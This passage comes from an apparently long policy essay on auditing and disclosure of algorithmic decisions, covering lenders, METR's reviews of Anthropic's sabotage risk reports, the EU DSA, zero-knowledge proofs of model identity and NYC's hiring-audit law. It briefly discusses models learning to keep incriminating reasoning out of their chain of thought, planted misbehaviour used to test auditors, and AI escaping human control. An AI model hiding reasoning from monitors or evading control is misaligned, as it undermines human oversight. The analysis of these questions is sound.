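They treat an explanation as a simple rule that holds for a limited region around the applicant, such as "we refuse people with less than two years of credit history and more than £5,000 of card debt". To check it, the organisation has to find other applicants who fit the description and see whether the lender refused them too. Let $\lambda$ be the share of all applicants who fit the narrowest description the lender uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to

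$$\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

and that a procedure exists that succeeds with about that many.

This is manageable for short explanations. If each condition fits half of all applicants, independently of the others, three conditions fit one applicant in 8, so 800 letters would give about 100 people to compare. Twenty conditions fit about one applicant in a million, and most lenders would never see a second such applicant. Narrow regions can also be unavoidable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple case in which every explanation of a common type either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

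They conclude that groups of users can never be sure of explanations of complex, high-dimensional models. The result doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region. They also accept that some explanations based on small tables of data can be audited, which is closer to the lender's case. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the lender was honest, because "short credit history" might correctly predict refusals among similar applicants even if the model had used their postcodes.

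The auditor in this proof receives a random sample of real cases and can't run the model. An auditor who can run it can make up a second applicant who fits the description instead of waiting for one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see giving auditors more access as the only way forward, but don't work out how much access would be enough.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes redacted reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In 2025 it chose its own reviewer for one report, METR, gave it both the full and redacted versions, and asked it to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed how much the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they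 affected anything METR disagreed with.

METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. They covered, for example, how Anthropic filters its training data. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise the evidence it had removed about differences between its models, and Anthropic did so.

The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text. When METR asked for details, which a reader of the public version would not have known to do, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

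METR could verify only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's official answers. Anthropic appealed for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It also couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication. It made no changes to that text, but it had revised its own report in response to METR's drafts. Over the same period, METR's list of issues shrank from 23 to 12, and the public saw only the shorter list. In 2026 METR began publishing its review of the original report alongside its review of the corrected one. Readers could then learn that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that METR accepted the report's conclusion but thought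 its evidence inadequate. METR also reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's control over its auditors' text varied during 2026. In September, it could edit METR's summary of a test of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR then approved (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

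In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that the team has six people, with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic could still remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR had the right to reveal this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also published a partial disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic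 risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR saw far more in 2026 than in 2025, but the public saw a smaller share of the evidence that mattered. This may be hard to avoid, because the evidence that reveals most about how fast a company is progressing is also what rivals would most want.

### An audit that companies could quietly leave

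METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company which non-public information could be published. It then wrote a public report that the companies had no right to approve, though it sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

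Before approving the use of its information, a company could leave without METR telling anyone. The public report names four participants, but under these terms a fifth could have joined, disliked METR's findings and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

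METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies and that this affected the exercise. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it challenged few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. METR seems financially independent, since it is funded by donations and tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But companies give it free use of their models, and it can't do this kind of work if they withdraw access. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

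A lender's auditor would usually have a more familiar conflict of interest, because the lender pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. A regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting the fees itself.

### Access that a company can't refuse to everyone

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to share data with researchers whom regulators approve. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that these now include ChatGPT, which regulators classed as a search engine because there was no category for AI services.

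The Irish regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes two routes. Researchers can apply directly to a platform for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For other data, a regulator must vet them and their project, which has to concern risks to society in the EU or what platforms do about those risks. The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025 and extends to data on how platforms' algorithms work, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025).

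Vetted researchers' access to platform data started slowly. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) cites a European Commission official as saying that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that nobody had received any data. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

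DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) looks back on one rejected request. Researchers had high hopes for the vetted route because platforms were offering less data. X, for example, charges high fees for access, and Meta withdrew CrowdTangle, one of its data tools. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research under Article 40.

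The route for public data has also had trouble. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines what the decision means for researchers.

METR published its 2025 review about ten weeks after receiving Anthropic's draft, because Anthropic wanted the review. Vetted researchers had received nothing after nearly seven months. However, they choose their own questions, and a platform with something to hide can't opt out. It is too early to call the scheme a failure based on its first 50 requests, but so far a company's goodwill has secured access faster than a legal right has. Researchers who want to study a lender have no comparable right.

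The same Act makes platforms publish risk assessments and the results of outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their publication built an AI tool for searching them.

### Proving which model made the decision

Even an auditor who has read every tree can't be sure that the lender will use the same trees the following week. A *cryptographic commitment* addresses this problem. The lender runs the model's file through a standard function that produces a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint, but changing a single tree would change the fingerprint. The auditor confirms that the fingerprint belongs to the model they examined, and the lender publishes it.

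The lender then attaches a *zero-knowledge proof* to each decision. If $c$ is the published fingerprint, $x$ the application and $y$ the estimate, the proof shows that the lender has a model $M$ for which

$$H(M)=c\quad\text{and}\quad M(x)=y$$

where $H$ is the fingerprint function. Anyone can check the proof with a short program, and it reveals nothing else about $M$. The applicant would know that the audited model produced the 14%, without learning what is in it.

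*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through a very similar case, in which a regulator checks a bank's credit-risk model. The bank also commits to a set of approved input data, so it can't pass the check by running the right model on the wrong data.

Proofs require a lot of computation for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a response. A customer could use it to catch a middleman secretly substituting a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

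A supplier could instead produce proofs for a random 1% of its responses, chosen by the customer after the responses have been given. That would add 70% to 95% to the computing bill. If the supplier had swapped the model for 3% of responses, a check of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since $1-0.97^{100}\approx 0.95$, and the supplier could not produce a valid proof for it. The lender's 300 trees need much less computation than a language model, so the lender might be able to afford a proof for every applicant.

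The proof shows only which model ran and on what data, not whether the model is fair, whether the missed payments in the file belong to the applicant, or whether the loan officer followed the estimate.

### Trusting the auditor instead of the lender

One objection to confidential audits is that applicants have to trust the auditor instead of the lender, and can't check either. The reply is that an audited summary is still better than an unaudited one.

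Suppose 30 of 100 lenders have a serious fault and all 100 publish summaries that mention none. An auditor who catches 70% of faults and raises no false alarms will fail 21 lenders and pass 79, of which 9 have a fault. A reader who sees a pass can lower their estimate of the chance of a fault from 30% to about 11%. If the auditor catches only 10% of faults, 97 lenders pass and 27 of them have a fault, so a pass lowers the estimate only to about 28%. People who take a pass as proof of good conduct would then be worse off than if nobody had audited the lenders.

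The value of a confidential audit also depends on how much control the audited organisations have over the report. If 21 of 100 audited lenders fail and can withdraw silently, a pass is as informative as before, but nobody learns which lenders failed. If they can edit the conclusion, all 100 pass and a pass is uninformative. A right to edit conclusions is therefore more damaging than a right to withdraw, and both are worse than a right to remove trade secrets from an otherwise independent report.

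Readers can't see how often an auditor misses faults, but somebody could measure this by planting faults in copies of a model and counting how many the auditor finds. Anthropic's 2025 report cited tests in which auditors looked for misbehaviour that researchers had trained into a model. METR thought the planted behaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it was little evidence that the auditors would find subtler faults.

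Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor can verify a claim only if there is an agreed way to tell whether it is true, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If the answer depends on judgment, other experts need the evidence so they can argue about it. METR's experience in October supports this, because much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

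The lender's claims are easier to audit. An auditor can recalculate an error rate, or rerun an application with card balances £2,300 lower, and two competent auditors should get the same answer. For claims like these, confidential access could reasonably replace publication of the trees, provided the lender publishes who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see and what the lender made the auditor remove. Casper and colleagues likewise hold that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

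An audit can't replace the applicant's letter. An auditor might correctly report that 98% of the lender's letters are accurate, but only the applicant can see from their own letter that the two missed payments it cites belong to somebody else.

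## What does disclosure cost, and do organisations comply?

Disclosure often takes time from people who do not benefit from it. When a lender explains how it decides on loans, a data scientist writes the documentation, the model's supplier answers the lender's questions, a loan officer takes phone calls about the explanatory letter, and the applicant has to read it.

Some of this work takes small organisations far more time per customer. Suppose it takes 400 hours to document a model. A bank with 100,000 applicants a year spends about 14 seconds per applicant, while a credit union with 1,000 applicants spends 24 minutes. Checking letters, however, takes both lenders the same time per refusal, say one minute.

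The lender's accounts leave out readers' time. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, cites research suggesting that people would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy information companies expect them to act on. Jonathan Obar, whose work Bates and colleagues discuss, proposes that people hand this reading to intermediaries similar to accountants. That could help an applicant who can't follow the lender's letter, but somebody would have to pay the intermediary.

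Official estimates of these costs tend to bundle disclosure with other duties. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency that sets certification rules for hospital software, cut many of those rules and put the saving at $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the assumptions: net savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, continuing forever and discounted at 7%. The sum is roughly

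$$\frac{\$108.1\text{ million}}{0.07}\approx \$1.54\text{ billion}$$

With a discount rate of 3%, the same annual saving would be worth $3.6 billion. The saving would come from abolishing 14 requirements and revising seven, and only part of one revision concerns disclosing how predictive tools work. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimates that an earlier and larger set of cuts would save developers 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 each, but that figure also combines all the changes.

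There seems to be no official estimate of what employers spend on audits under New York's hiring law, or of how long applicants spend looking for the results.

### Why an employer's silence may be lawful

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has had to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and race, and publish the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, this notice must state the qualifications and characteristics the tool evaluates, the type and source of the data, how long the employer keeps it, and how to request an alternative process. The employer can refuse that request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

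The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

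For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice.

The other 373 employers may not have been legally required to publish an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Whether an employer is covered can therefore depend on weights that applicants can't see. For example, an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, is covered. If it instead gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, it isn't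 covered, as long as the score can't overrule the other factors.

The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer might:

- use no such tool
- use one without knowing about the law
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law
- be waiting for an auditor
- have an audit but keep it private to reduce its legal risk
- send notices to applicants by email or post
- have published the documents somewhere hard to find

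The first and third reasons would make an employer's silence lawful if it has judged its tool correctly, and the sixth would explain a missing notice. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

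The figure of 18 in 391 isn't a citywide compliance rate. The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell graduates, the law had been in force for only about four months, and students couldn't see notices sent after someone applies.

### Audits that stayed in the drawer

The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit that showed low ratios in two areas.

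An employer might withhold a bad audit because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and losing such a case could cost much more. *Null Compliance* can't prove that this is why so few low ratios appeared, but one would expect this pattern if employers mostly published good results.

Applicants got little from the documents in any case. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audit reports, and often failed to find them. Only 31% of the documents they identified as audit reports were audit reports, and none of those explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

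The law may still have changed what employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether that helped applicants is unclear, since the law doesn't require bias audits of human recruiters.

### The same companies, checked twice

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly and reviewed companies' compliance inaccurately.

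The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had found one. Some of the 17 may be lawful, for the same reasons that the students' empty searches may be. But both groups applied the same law, so its vague wording can't fully explain the gap between their counts.

The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits, according to the comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The law's design is weak here because enforcement depends on complaints, and an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain. The employers that hide most are therefore the least likely to be investigated. The audit made 13 recommendations. The city promised improvements, according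 to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### The label on hospital software

New York made the organisation that uses the tool responsible for disclosure, although most employers lease their tools from a supplier. A US rule for health software made the supplier responsible.

American hospitals keep patients' records in software that often includes predictive tools, such as an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ONC (2024) revised the certification requirements for these tools. From January 2025, developers that supplied such a tool with certified software had to give its users 31 facts about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, the patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how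 the developer tested and monitored it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The information went to what Healthcare Dive called a "limited set of identified users", not the general public, so this was a form of tiered access.

In December 2025 ONC proposed abolishing the duty. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. ONC also argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety fell under the Food and Drug Administration and a federal rule against discrimination. Developers had long worried about the workload and tight deadlines, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

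Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the duty. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the information to a nutrition label. Other opponents said the information's main readers were the staff who buy software and oversee its safety, not bedside clinicians. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review, leaving only the rule against discrimination.

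ONC was probably right about clinicians, since a doctor answering a sepsis alarm has no time to read about training data. But a purchasing committee might open the document only once and reject the tool because of it. Counting the hospitals that changed a decision because of what they read would settle the argument, but neither side seems to have collected that data.

ONC issued its final rule on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC abolished 14 of the programme's 60 requirements, down from the 34 it had proposed. It still dropped the 31 facts and the risk management duty, with effect from 28 December. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software's developers, welcomed several of the changes but did not single out this one.

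Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but this moves some of the work to them. Suppose a developer needs 200 hours to prepare the information for everyone. If 300 hospitals instead spend two hours each asking for it, and the developer spends an hour answering each one, the total is 900 hours. If only 20 hospitals ask, the total falls to 60 hours, less than under the original duty, but the other 280 use the tool without the information.

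### Nobody's job at the BBC

Organisations can also fall short of their own rules. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) reports on interviews with 22 BBC staff in late 2023, including data scientists, designers, editors and lawyers. The BBC had adopted principles for machine learning that included transparency, and the staff said openness was essential to keeping the audience's trust.

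They disagreed about whose job it was. Some pointed to the people who set editorial policy, others to the responsible AI team or the lawyers. One designer had "no idea who's responsible now", and another said "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". A member of the responsible AI staff said some colleagues started thinking about explanations only once they had a prototype. By then a team may have forgotten why it picked one dataset over another.

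Explaining systems inside the BBC took time too. Staff had to record their choices in decision logs and get approval from several departments, and one editor complained that people were "in meetings all the time". In one case a large technology company wouldn't say how its tool worked, and the BBC's lawyers had to help work out a solution. A data manager said the approvals were useful because they forced teams to explain their decisions to people outside the team.

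Talking to other departments could reveal problems that the algorithm's developers might miss. One editor described a recommendation system that followed a serious documentary on eating disorders with a light-hearted programme about liposuction. An editor would immediately spot this problem, which click counts might not show.

In January 2024 the BBC introduced a framework with committees, a questionnaire and compulsory training, intended to clarify who does what. The interviews ended before it began, so they don't cover its effects. Cools worked alongside the BBC's responsible innovation team and found interviewees through a contact and then through other interviewees. The sample probably overrepresents people who care about transparency, which makes their confusion about responsibility more significant.

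### Is voluntary disclosure growing?

AI developers have been free to decide how much to publish about most aspects of their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the third edition, from December 2025.

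Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The scores don't show that a typical developer withdrew a third of what it had published. They also don't support the hope that competition for a good reputation will steadily make companies more open. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models.

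### Cost, vague duties or weak enforcement?

The work of producing documents does not seem to be the main obstacle to publishing them. Some New York employers paid for audits and then withheld them, probably because of the legal risk. IBM's score also suggests that a large company can afford the work, and xAI has the money for it too. Limited resources are a more convincing explanation in small organisations, and so are demands on staff time, as at the BBC, but nobody there measured how many hours the approvals took.

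Vague duties fit the New York evidence better, since 23 of the 26 employers who replied said the law didn't cover them, and they may have been right. The audit requirements were vague too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city left auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Vague wording can also lead to minimal disclosure rather than silence, as when AI developers complied with California's demand for a "high-level summary" of training data by publishing very little detail. At the BBC, by contrast, the principle was clear enough, but nobody had assigned the work.

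The comptroller's audit is the best evidence of weak enforcement, because his staff found many potential violations that the department had missed. It doesn't show how many employers would have complied if they had expected an inspection. Penalties aren't always necessary, since Britain's register of government algorithms has grown quickly without them. But British departments answer to the government that made the rule, and publishing a record doesn't usually give potential litigants evidence against them.

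These causes can also reinforce each other. An inspector can't easily penalise an employer for breaking a duty when the employer decides what it covers. New York could test this by requiring every large employer to file a one-line statement that it does or doesn't use a covered tool. A false statement would be easier to punish than silence, and researchers would know how many audits there should be.

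### Documents counted, harms uncounted

Nearly all of these figures count documents. Even a good count can be hard to interpret. In August, City & State (2026) reported criticism of New York City for relying on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. The increase could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

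Counting the decisions that people corrected would be more informative, and it's sometimes possible. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a trial in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and after clinicians reviewed them, 84% were approved. If the clinicians let the AI's approvals stand, they approved about 58% of the requests that it hadn't (22 of every 38). These weren't necessarily all mistakes, because some may have been difficult cases that the system was right to pass to a person.

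The public learned this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A document describing the AI's training data and intended use wouldn't have contained the figure.

New York's published audits give selection rates, but they can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows which employers haven't published audits or how employers hired before the law. If low ratios between groups' selection rates disappear from the audits, employers may have bought fairer software or stopped publishing.

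A lender could measure the effect of its disclosure with an experiment. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people and randomly sends half a standard letter and half a fuller one that shows the entries from their credit file. If 20 people in the first group get a refusal reversed because of wrong data, and 70 in the second, the fuller letter led to about 50 extra corrections. If each fuller letter costs an additional £2, the 5,000 letters cost £10,000 more, or about £200 for each extra correction. The lender would also have to count the hours staff spent on complaints that failed, and the applicants' time.
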